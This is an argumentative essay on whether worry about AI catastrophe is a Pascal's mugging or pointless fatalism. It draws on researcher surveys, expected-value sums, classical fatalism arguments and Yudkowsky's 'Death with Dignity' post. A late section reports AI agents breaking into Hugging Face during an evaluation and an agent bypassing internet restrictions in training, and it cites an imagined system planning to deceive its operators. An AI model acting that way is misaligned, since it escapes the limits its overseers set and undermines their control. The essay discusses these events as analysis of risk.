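Many of the figures in circulation come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the group questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked about half of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the peer-reviewed paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38%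 and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, just over half of the 1,489 people who answered put the risk at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more.

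Some people from the leading companies give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The makers of the series admitted that they had found people through their own contacts, and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

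The lowest recent figures come from a panel that had to forecast a more precisely defined event. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked them to suppose either that AI progress by 2030 is slow, so that AI is merely a capable assistant, or that it is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

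| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. The institute's definition includes a disaster that kills 10% of humanity even if the rest recover, but not a permanent AI takeover that kills hardly anyone.

### What the estimates are worth

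There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so all these numbers are judgements. AI Impacts itself warned that even experts may be inaccurate about something so unprecedented. Researchers who know how to train a model don't necessarily know how governments and armies would respond to it, and few have a track record as forecasters.

Their answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. If a change of wording can move the answer by 56 years, the rise from 5% to 10% in the estimated risk of catastrophe may not mean much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected that asking about extinction encourages people to think of AI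 as an existential threat. The question also has no deadline and doesn't specify whether governments will take precautions. Two people equally afraid of unregulated AI might answer 2% and 20% because only the first expects strict regulation.

People who choose to answer a survey about AI catastrophe may be more worried about it than those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience for an event on the subject at Harvard put the risk at 50.5% on average beforehand, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to spend an evening on AI catastrophe are presumably more worried than most. But even if everyone who ignored the AI Impacts survey invitation, or whose answers the group did not use, would have answered zero, the average across all 19,874 invitations would still be about 1.4%.

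The researchers disagree with one another too. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania points out that the 25th percentile estimate in the 2024 survey was 1% and the 75th was 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported a similar split in a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others thought it low, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

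AI models agree with each other much more closely than researchers do, but their agreement doesn't help in estimating the risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. Nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the same share of researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk doubts that the models reached this view independently, because published surveys were probably in their training data and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters.

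All this makes 10% a poor measurement. But to call the risk Pascalian, a critic has to be confident that it is minuscule, and widespread disagreement is a bad reason for confidence. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the researchers who say 10% are right, and that otherwise the risk is zero, should still estimate the risk at 0.1%. That is ten trillion times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

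### A low bar for large disasters

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the critics have the burden of proof backwards. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A hospital tests many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending one heart attack patient home is much worse than a wasted test. In Price's view, anyone who wants to set aside the risk of human extinction likewise needs a far stronger case than someone who only wants others to investigate it.

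His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, had warned that the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. The forecast for launch day was below freezing, and the engineers spent hours the day before arguing for a delay. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and NASA went ahead.

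NASA's management told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 missions in all and lost two crews, so the engineers were much closer.

Price thinks an AI that might threaten the whole species should be much safer than that. He suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He would treat that as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The median estimate in the 2024 survey is a million times higher.

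Price anticipates the objection that his rule invites Pascal's mugging, because if even a minute probability of a big enough disaster counts, the safety team could forbid any launch forever. He answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities "are very far from tiny".

That is a fair answer to a critic who thinks the catastrophe is too improbable to worry about, but it leaves the rule with no minimum probability. At odds of 1 in 100, a shuttle flight had an expected loss of 0.07 lives. A disaster that killed 8 billion people would have the same expected loss at odds of about 1 in 114 billion, and if we also counted future generations, an even smaller probability would be enough. Deciding when a warning is too speculative to deserve attention therefore takes more than this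 rule.

The Challenger comparison also relies on an unstated assumption that people who know a risk is high can do something about it. NASA's managers could have avoided almost all of that day's danger by waiting for warmer weather, but not everyone who hears that an AI catastrophe is likely can clearly do something about it.

### A high risk that nobody can reduce

An example from the online debate over the charge shows why this matters. In it, God has announced that he will toss a fair coin to decide whether all of humanity goes to heaven or hell. A stranger says he can fix the toss and will do it in exchange for your wallet. You don't believe him, but he reminds you how many people will suffer if you are wrong. When you complain that this is a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

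Nobody should find that convincing. The probability of hell is high, but the probability that giving up your wallet will save anyone from it is as tiny as it was in the original mugging. The example would work just as well with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth. In both cases, the probability that paying will make a difference determines whether you should pay.

So the reply that AI catastrophe is likely needs the extra premise that if the risk is high, whoever is deciding can reduce it. People who give this reply often assume the premise because they are thinking about what society should do, and for society it is plausible. A government with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies can inspect them, restrict what they release or order them to stop. But the charge of Pascal's mugging often comes up when somebody is wondering whether to leave a job to work on AI safety,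 and one person has none of those powers.

Others who call concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's mugging object less to small probabilities than to estimates without a track record, and they don't want politicians to pass laws based on a hunch. Their complaint has some merit. If an astronomer calculated from decades of observations that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of preventing an asteroid impact, we could use that figure directly in a cost-benefit calculation. The same figure for a stranger's magic powers could be wrong by any amount. Estimates of AI risk fall somewhere in between. People can inspect the arguments and experiments behind them, but nobody has checked the estimates against a series of similar events. This is a reason to adjust them sceptically and to pay for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the true probability is negligible.

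### Whether one person's chance is too small

Defenders of AI safety work sometimes say that an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is higher than it looks. They argue that a handful of presidents and chief executives will make the important decisions, and that most people are only about four introductions away from them. You might persuade someone who persuades someone else, and so on up to the White House.

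But you have to multiply the probabilities along such a chain. If you have a one in ten chance of influencing each person through the one before, your chance of reaching the fourth is 1 in 10,000. At one in a hundred per step, it is 1 in 100 million. The president would still have to do something that averted a catastrophe. We can infer very little from the shortness of the chain until we know how likely you are to influence the person at each step.

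One estimate from the same debate is that a typical AI safety worker lowers the probability of catastrophe by perhaps 50 in a million (1 in 20,000), or less. With 8 billion lives at stake, a reduction of 50 in a million would save 400,000 lives in expectation. But 50 in a million is probably too high as an average. If 10,000 people each lowered the risk by that much, together they would lower it by 50 percentage points, which is impossible if the baseline is 10%. A field of that size would be doing well to cut the risk from 10% to 9%, which is an average of one in a million per person.

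We routinely take precautions against risks of about one in a million. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight, and such failures now cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have a spare engine's worth of power, and airlines make pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. A pilot who missed a single session would almost certainly not crash as a result, but few passengers would approve of skipping it. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact in the next century is between one in a million and one in 10 million. We may spend too much on some of these precautions, but a critic would have to show that by comparing their costs with their benefits, not just by pointing to the small probability.

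Voting is a similar case. In an election with 50 million voters, a rough estimate puts the chance of casting the decisive vote at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 5 million, depending on how close the race is. If the better party would make each of 50 million citizens £100 better off, the total benefit is £5 billion. Even at a 1 in 50 million chance, one vote then has an expected public benefit of £100, which is well worth half an hour of someone's time. A rule against acting on chances below one in a million would imply that nobody should vote.

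These comparisons make it hard to call one in a million a Pascalian probability, but neither involves much sacrifice. Fastening a seat belt takes two seconds and protects the person wearing it, while a career lasts about 80,000 hours. The person who offered the figure of 50 in a million thought it reasonable to vote, or to do some work on nuclear policy among other things, but Pascalian to devote a whole career to a cause with such slim odds. Others disagreed and asked whether it was Pascalian to fight in a war.

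Part of this disagreement is about how much a person gives up to work on AI safety. Someone who takes a salaried job in the field still earns a living and may enjoy the work, so they sacrifice only the difference between that job and their best alternative, not the full 80,000 hours of a career. That difference may be close to nothing for an engineer who would otherwise design advertising software, but it is much larger for a doctor who would have to abandon her patients. People don't generally expect building inspectors to justify their careers by their personal chance of preventing a collapse, and an AI safety engineer on a comparable salary may not need to either.

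Voting also differs from safety work in that you know which candidate your vote helps. In the coin example, too, the stranger can only fix the toss or fail to. But someone who works on AI safety might make catastrophe more likely, for instance by making a dangerous system reliable enough to sell, or by reassuring a government that should have intervened. Many people in the field believe that some of its respected projects do this, but they disagree about which ones. The chance of doing harm doesn't turn safety work into a mugging, but it means that someone who has established that their chance of mattering is one in a million may still not know whether to act.

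### The sums for an engineer and a government

An action meant to prevent a catastrophe could also cause one, so we can split the probability that it makes a difference in two. Let *a* be the probability that the action averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and *h* the probability that it causes one that otherwise wouldn't have happened. The expected number of lives saved, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, is (*a* − *h*) × 8 billion. The inputs below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

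Suppose an engineer has a 3 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe over her career and a 2 in a million chance of causing one. Her expected contribution is:

**(0.000003 − 0.000002) × 8 billion = 8,000 lives**

She could instead keep a better-paid job and give $20,000 a year to a health charity for 40 years. If the charity saves a life for every $5,000, her donations would save 160 people. On expected value alone, AI safety is the better choice by a wide margin. But if her chance of causing a catastrophe were 4 in a million rather than 2, the expected result would be 8,000 deaths, and she has no way to measure either chance that precisely. And if she ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000, she should choose the charity, because her work on AI would have no expected value.

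Now suppose that a government requires AI companies to let outside inspectors test powerful systems, and gives the inspectors the power to halt a release. The policy has a 2% chance of averting a catastrophe. It also has a 1% chance of causing one, perhaps by driving development to a country with weaker rules. Its expected benefit is:

**(0.02 − 0.01) × 8 billion = 80 million lives**

Even if the policy cost $100 billion, that would be $1,250 per life saved in expectation, while American regulators commonly accept costs of several million dollars per life. A probability of 1% or 2% is also above any sensible threshold for ignoring a risk. The government, too, could be wrong about which of the two chances is greater, but it can order tests, demand data from the companies, and repeal the policy if it turns out badly. A government could therefore be right to act on AI risk even if a cautious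 engineer with the same estimate of that risk could reasonably leave the work to others.

But the two cases are connected, because 10,000 engineers who each lower the risk by one in a million would together lower it by one percentage point, as much as the government's policy does. If each of them follows the threshold rule and declines, the world loses 80 million lives in expectation because each thought their own part too small to count. The roofer who never wears a harness makes the same mistake over time. The engineers would do better to agree on a common policy and judge its total effect.

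This doesn't quite oblige any one engineer to join. She doesn't control the other 9,999, and her absence lowers the group's chance of success by only one in a million. But a government, company or large charity can decide for the whole group by hiring it. When one of them is deciding, critics can't dismiss the programme by dividing its effect among the staff.

### Whether the concern distracts from present harms

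Other critics worry less about the odds of catastrophe than about talk of it distracting from AI's present risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If talk of extinction crowds out these present problems, even a well-founded concern might do more harm than good. The editorial also suggested that such talk benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

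Price asks why we shouldn't care about both the immediate and the long-term risks of AI. Any sound system for governing AI has to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit what anyone can do later. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason for specialists in the two kinds of risk to work together. He also faults *Nature* for dismissing the concerns of leading scientists without the expertise to show that they were wrong. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim that attention to long-term risks distracts from immediate ones, which could be true even if the scientists are right about the danger.

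The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

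AI researchers seem able to hold both concerns as well. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, but the largest group chose malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years.

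The experiments are good evidence that the public doesn't have a fixed supply of worry. They don't show whether a parliament with time for one AI bill would neglect discrimination to focus on extinction risk, or whether a foundation would move its grants. Parliamentary time and grant money are limited, but some measures serve both purposes, since inspectors with access to a company's models could test them for discrimination as well as for dangerous capabilities. Where the purposes compete, critics of AI safety spending have an ordinary disagreement about priorities, and they can argue for theirs without accusing anyone of falling for a Pascal's mugging.

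## The argument that an imminent catastrophe makes action pointless

Someone can accept that an AI catastrophe is likely and still see no reason to do anything about it. Written out in steps, the futility argument is:

1. An AI catastrophe is very close, or almost certain.
2. If so, nothing we do now will change whether it happens.
3. There is no point in paying for an action that won't change whether it happens.
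4. So there is no point in acting to prevent it.

Premise 3 is a little too strong. A policy that only delayed the catastrophe by a year would still give 8 billion people another year of life. Most of the dispute is over premise 2, because an event can be close or likely and still be preventable. People who accept premise 2 usually have some further reason for it, and their reasons differ.

Some people believe the outcome is already fixed. They may think it wrong to build machines far more intelligent than people, but say companies will do it anyway. In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined the managers of an AI laboratory reasoning similarly. When a researcher warns them that their new system might be planning to deceive its operators, they carry on, partly because rival projects are close behind and partly because they think nobody can do anything if the gloomy predictions are right.

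Others believe there is no time left for anything to work. An August 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for years, gives a set of answers to the question in its title, *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* Reprogenetics means using genetic technology to influence the traits of future children. Its supporters hope that exceptionally intelligent people could work out how to make AI safe, but those people would first have to be born and grow up.

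A third group believe that they personally have too little influence to matter. *Open letter to doomers*, addressed to people who expect a catastrophe, agrees that its readers and their present friends are not enough to change the world, and says they therefore need to talk to many more people, including people they disagree with. The letter accepts premise 2 for one person but rejects it for a large enough group, as in the earlier example of the engineers, who could achieve together what none of them could achieve alone.

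Finally, some people think action might help but the odds are hopeless. João (2025), in *Debugging Despair ~> A bet about Satisfaction and Values*, took Yudkowsky to have "admitted defeat to AI", and asked why anyone would need a 0% chance of living to die with dignity. Yudkowsky's position was more complicated, but he did describe humanity's chances as roughly zero.

### The idle argument

Greek philosophers called the argument that a fixed outcome makes action pointless the "idle argument", because anyone who followed it would never do anything. Cicero recorded it in *On Fate*, a dialogue of 44 BC that the Logic Museum website reproduces in Latin and English. In his example, a sick person is fated either to recover or not to recover. According to the argument, the fated outcome will happen whether or not the person calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

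Hardly anybody accepted that conclusion. The Stoics taught that fate governs everything, and their critics used the idle argument to show that this belief was absurd. Cicero noticed that the argument works just as well without fate. If it has always been true that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if it has always been false, you won't recover either way. The argument seems to need only the premise that one of the two things will happen, which nobody can deny. This may be why it has lasted so long. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes that philosophers were still discussing it some two thousand years later.

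The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied by separating simple facts from complex ones. It is a simple fact if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, because he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it would be silly to say that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. In these complex cases, fate includes the steps that lead to the outcome, and Chrysippus called the steps and the outcome "co-fated". Your recovery from an illness may be co-fated with your calling the doctor.

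Carneades, a leading critic of the Stoics, thought this reply was careless. If earlier causes settle everything, he argued, they also settle whether you call the doctor, and then nothing is in your power. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded that fate doesn't govern everything. He and Chrysippus were arguing about free will, and the sick man can decide whether to call a doctor without settling that question. Whichever of them is right, he may recover because he called one or die because he didn't.

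Chrysippus showed only that an outcome can depend on what we do. He accepted that some outcomes don't, such as the day of Socrates' death. If an AI catastrophe were one of these, working to prevent it would be useless, just as calling a doctor is useless to a patient whose disease has no treatment. To find out whether it is one, we would have to learn about AI companies, governments and safety research, because we can't settle the question by logic.

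Leibniz discussed the idle argument in the early eighteenth century in his *Theodicy*, a book about why God permits evil. He called the argument the "lazy reason" and gave much the same answer as Chrysippus. If the future is already determined, so are its causes, and an event happens because somebody does what leads to it.

He also noticed that people use the lazy reason selectively. In the preface, excerpted in Dallas Baptist University's *Leibniz's Theodicy (1706)*, he observed that people leave a house that is about to collapse rather than wait for fate. But when advised to protect their health with a better diet, they answer that their days are numbered. They reason this way when the harm is distant and uncertain and the remedy is unpleasant. Once the illness they neglected draws near, they will try even the most ridiculous cures. Leibniz pointed out that if the lazy reason were valid,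 it would apply to every decision, including the easy ones.

But a person who thinks AI safety is futile and still wears a seat belt isn't necessarily inconsistent, because he may believe that seat belts work and AI safety research doesn't. Leibniz's objection applies only to someone who argues simply that what will be will be. The pattern Leibniz described is also partly reversed for AI, since people often declare the problem hopeless when they come to think it is near.

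### Precautions in an air raid

The philosopher Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) describes a modern version from wartime London. In his account, the siren sounds and he sets off for the shelter, but a fatalist stops him. The fatalist argues that a bomb either will kill Dummett that night or won't. If it will, his precautions won't work, and if it won't, he doesn't need them. Londoners extended this reasoning to individual bombs, saying that a bomb that was going to kill you had your number on it and there was no point in hiding from it.

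Dummett accepted that if you are going to die in the raid, any precautions you take will fail. But he objected to the claim that if you are going to survive, precautions are superfluous. You may survive because you go to the shelter.

The mistake is in how the argument uses the word "if". Logicians often use the word in a loose sense, in which "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true or A is false. Suppose that you will go to the shelter and will survive the night. In the loose sense, "if you take no precautions, you will survive" is true because you will survive. But "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" is also true, because you will take precautions. The statements sound contradictory, but both are true in this sense, so the fatalist can't use the first to prove that the shelter makes no difference.

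Someone defending this argument might say that they meant "if" in its everyday sense, as a claim about what would happen. But then the first step of the argument fails, because the fact that you will survive the night in a shelter doesn't imply that you would have survived it in the street.

In discussing whether anyone can affect the past, Dummett argued that if I think I can predict that something won't happen, I can't consistently believe that I am able to bring it about. By the same reasoning, someone who predicts with certainty that AI will kill everyone must already have concluded that nobody can stop it. The prediction is therefore not evidence that action is useless, because the person making it has assumed this, and we are entitled to ask why.

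### Why doing nothing seems to win

The fatalist's reasoning looks better in a table. Suppose a precaution means losing 1 unit and a catastrophe means losing 1,000, where the units could be money, lives or anything else.

| | Catastrophe happens | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −1,001 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 |

Doing nothing is better by 1 in each column, whether or not the catastrophe happens. So it seems that you should do nothing, however likely the catastrophe is. This is called dominance reasoning, and it is often sound. If you prefer tea to coffee both when it rains and when it is dry, you can order tea without checking the forecast.

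But ordering tea doesn't affect the weather. Dominance reasoning is sound only if your choice doesn't affect which column you end up in, and the purpose of a precaution is to affect exactly that. The table compares someone who took the precaution and suffered the catastrophe with someone who did nothing and suffered it. It leaves out the person who avoided the catastrophe by taking the precaution.

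Probabilities put that person back. If the precaution lowers the risk from 50% to 49%, the expected results are:

**do nothing: 0.50 × (−1,000) = −500**

**take the precaution: 0.49 × (−1,000) − 1 = −491**

The precaution is better by 9, though it lost in both columns. Changing the size of the risk, or of the reduction, gives these results:

| Risk if you do nothing | Risk with the precaution | Expected result of doing nothing | Expected result of the precaution |
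|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | −500 | −491 |
| 90% | 89% | −900 | −891 |
| 100% | 99% | −1,000 | −991 |
| 90% | 89.9% | −900 | −900 |
| 90% | 90% | −900 | −901 |

The gain is 9 whether the risk starts at 50%, 90% or 100%. Even a catastrophe that is certain to happen unless somebody acts is worth acting against. The precaution breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is the number of units it uses divided by the number lost in the catastrophe. In the last row, the precaution doesn't reduce the risk and wastes 1 unit, so the futility argument is correct in that case.

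Another way to repair the reasoning is to choose columns that the precaution can't affect. With a risk of 50% that falls to 49%, and assuming the precaution never causes a catastrophe itself, there are three such possibilities:

| | Catastrophe either way (49%) | Safe either way (50%) | Catastrophe only without the precaution (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −1,001 | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

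The fatalist was right about the first two columns, which have a combined probability of 99%. There, the precaution achieves nothing and leaves you worse off by 1. In the third column, taking the precaution is better than doing nothing by 999, so doing nothing does not dominate. You can't tell beforehand which column you are in, just as a Londoner couldn't tell whether the shelter would be what saved him.

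Premise 2 therefore amounts to the claim that the third column is empty, or that the cases in it are too improbable to justify acting. This could be true, but it is an empirical claim about whether particular actions work, and a person could accept it for one action and reject it for another. How soon the catastrophe is due matters only insofar as it affects which actions work.

### Whether there is still time

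A short timeline rules out slow actions but leaves time for quick ones. If the decisive events come in 2028, a programme that depends on children not yet born will be too late, and a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate probably will be too. But a company can stop a training run or withhold a product within days of deciding to, and a government can sometimes pass an emergency measure in weeks. How to divide effort between the two kinds of action when nobody knows the date is a separate problem.

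The date on which AI becomes dangerous also depends largely on what a few companies do, whereas the argument assumes it is beyond human control. In 2026, some of these companies slowed down for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

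OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

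Some executives wanted a longer delay. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two" in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to bring in evaluators too.

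There are good reasons to doubt that such pauses last. OpenAI's August pause was short and covered only some of its training, and a company can often make up two lost weeks because its researchers can keep having ideas and its suppliers can keep delivering chips. Companies also worry about falling behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky predicted that if Google DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

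No one could count on the American government to enforce a slowdown either. In late September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The safety accord he and six technology companies signed that month was voluntary and had no legal force. About two months after Amodei's essay, METR reported that development at Anthropic had sped up.

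The pauses are therefore weak evidence that anyone has delayed dangerous AI by much, but better evidence that someone could. Companies under intense commercial pressure stopped valuable work within weeks of an alarming incident, without a law or treaty. A government that wanted to could presumably make them stop for longer. Anyone who says there is no time has to explain why that won't happen, or why the extra time would be useless. Either might be true, but a forecast of AI in 2027 doesn't establish either one, especially when the forecasters assume, as Lifland and his colleagues do, that nobody deliberately slows development.

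### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

The remaining possibility is that action could help but almost certainly won't help enough. The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022 about the imagined laboratory managers. According to its title, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he co-founded, had adopted "death with dignity" as its new strategy. The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was real. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI, after years of work, had failed to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match those of its designers. He thought everyone else's approaches would fail too.

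Despite its title, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post did not recommend giving up. He asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and abandoning a hopeless fight, and answered that this was ridiculous. He was worried about motivation, because when the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it still leaves it close to zero, and people find it hard to work for that. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that he had in mind people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it, and who often do nothing, or spend a large salary on short-term pleasures, instead of doing whatever has the best chance of working.

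Yudkowsky's remedy was a different goal. People should try to make humanity's efforts a little more dignified than they would otherwise have been, and he gave dignity a unit of measurement, the logarithm of the odds of survival. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Each time somebody doubles the odds, their logarithm to base 2 rises by one, and Yudkowsky counted that as one "bit" of dignity. If *p* is the probability of survival, the measure is:

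**log odds = log₂ (*p* / (1 − *p*))**

One bit always counts the same on this scale, although its effect on the probability varies enormously:

| Chance of survival before | Chance after one more bit | Increase in percentage points | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 800,000 |

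Seven bits would raise a 1% chance of survival to 56%, so humanity might survive if enough projects each contributed one. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but told his readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, more bad news to arrive, and then everyone to die.

Yudkowsky also used the idea of dignity to rule out some responses, including panicking in public and lying to keep people calm. He warned especially against a kind of reasoning that hopeless odds encourage. Someone has a scheme that will work only if an unlikely assumption is true, and he acts as though it were true because everyone is dead if it's false. Yudkowsky thought such schemes usually did harm. He objected that people never stop at one such assumption, because they dismiss the next unpleasant fact on the same grounds. After three independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance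 of being true, the person is planning for a world with a probability of less than 1% and neglecting work that might have helped in the real one.

He still allowed himself some rest. He had worked hardest when survival seemed about as likely as not, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. That seems reasonable, and the table shows why a bit was worth so much more to him when the odds were near even.

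### Objections to dying with dignity

Many readers disliked the slogan. To most people, "dying with dignity" means accepting death and stopping treatment for a terminal illness, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted. More than three years later, João read it as an admission of defeat, which suggests that the explanation never reached as many people as the title did.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, proposed another slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage and plans for the draws that would let her win, even if unlikely. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, with a name less likely to depress people. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation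 after hearing repeatedly that every plan would fail.

Commenters on Ladish's post pointed out that a card player knows what is left in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive an AI catastrophe. A person who is convinced that only one desperate plan remains may destroy a better chance that he hasn't noticed, and a hundred people each playing to their own outs might get in one another's way. Ladish replied that looking for outs was itself part of the plan, and that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. Yudkowsky's slogan risks making it easier to give up, and Ladish's risks making it easier to be reckless, but neither helps settle whether the odds are hopeless.

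A more serious problem is that bits are misleading when you are deciding whether to make an effort at all, because an extra bit earns the same dignity however little it raises the chance of survival. Bits and probabilities give the same answer when you are choosing between two ways of improving the odds, since whichever raises the probability more also raises the logarithmic odds more. The precaution discussed earlier costs 1 unit against a catastrophe that costs 1,000, so it must reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points to break even. If the chance of survival is 1%, an extra bit adds nearly a full percentage point, and the precaution is well worth its cost. If the chance is 0.01%, an extra bit adds only 0.01 points, and doing nothing is better.

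Supporters could answer that the loss of all human life is far more than 1,000 times as bad as the burden of any one precaution. This is true, but critics pointed out soon after the post appeared that it recreates the problem with Pascal's mugging, because the tiny probability is now the chance of success. Yudkowsky had written years earlier that the argument would be Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability. By 2022, he was describing humanity's chances as almost that small.

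One of the critics said that, as a rough threshold for decisions that affect all of humanity, he would start to discount chances of success below about 1 in 1,000, and would withdraw the objection if the chance was above 1%. He also gave an example of a long shot that is a worse use of money even without this discount. Spending $10 billion to reduce the chance of 10 billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 would save a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. A charity that distributes bednets can save lives for less, at least if we leave out the people who would never be born if the catastrophe happened.

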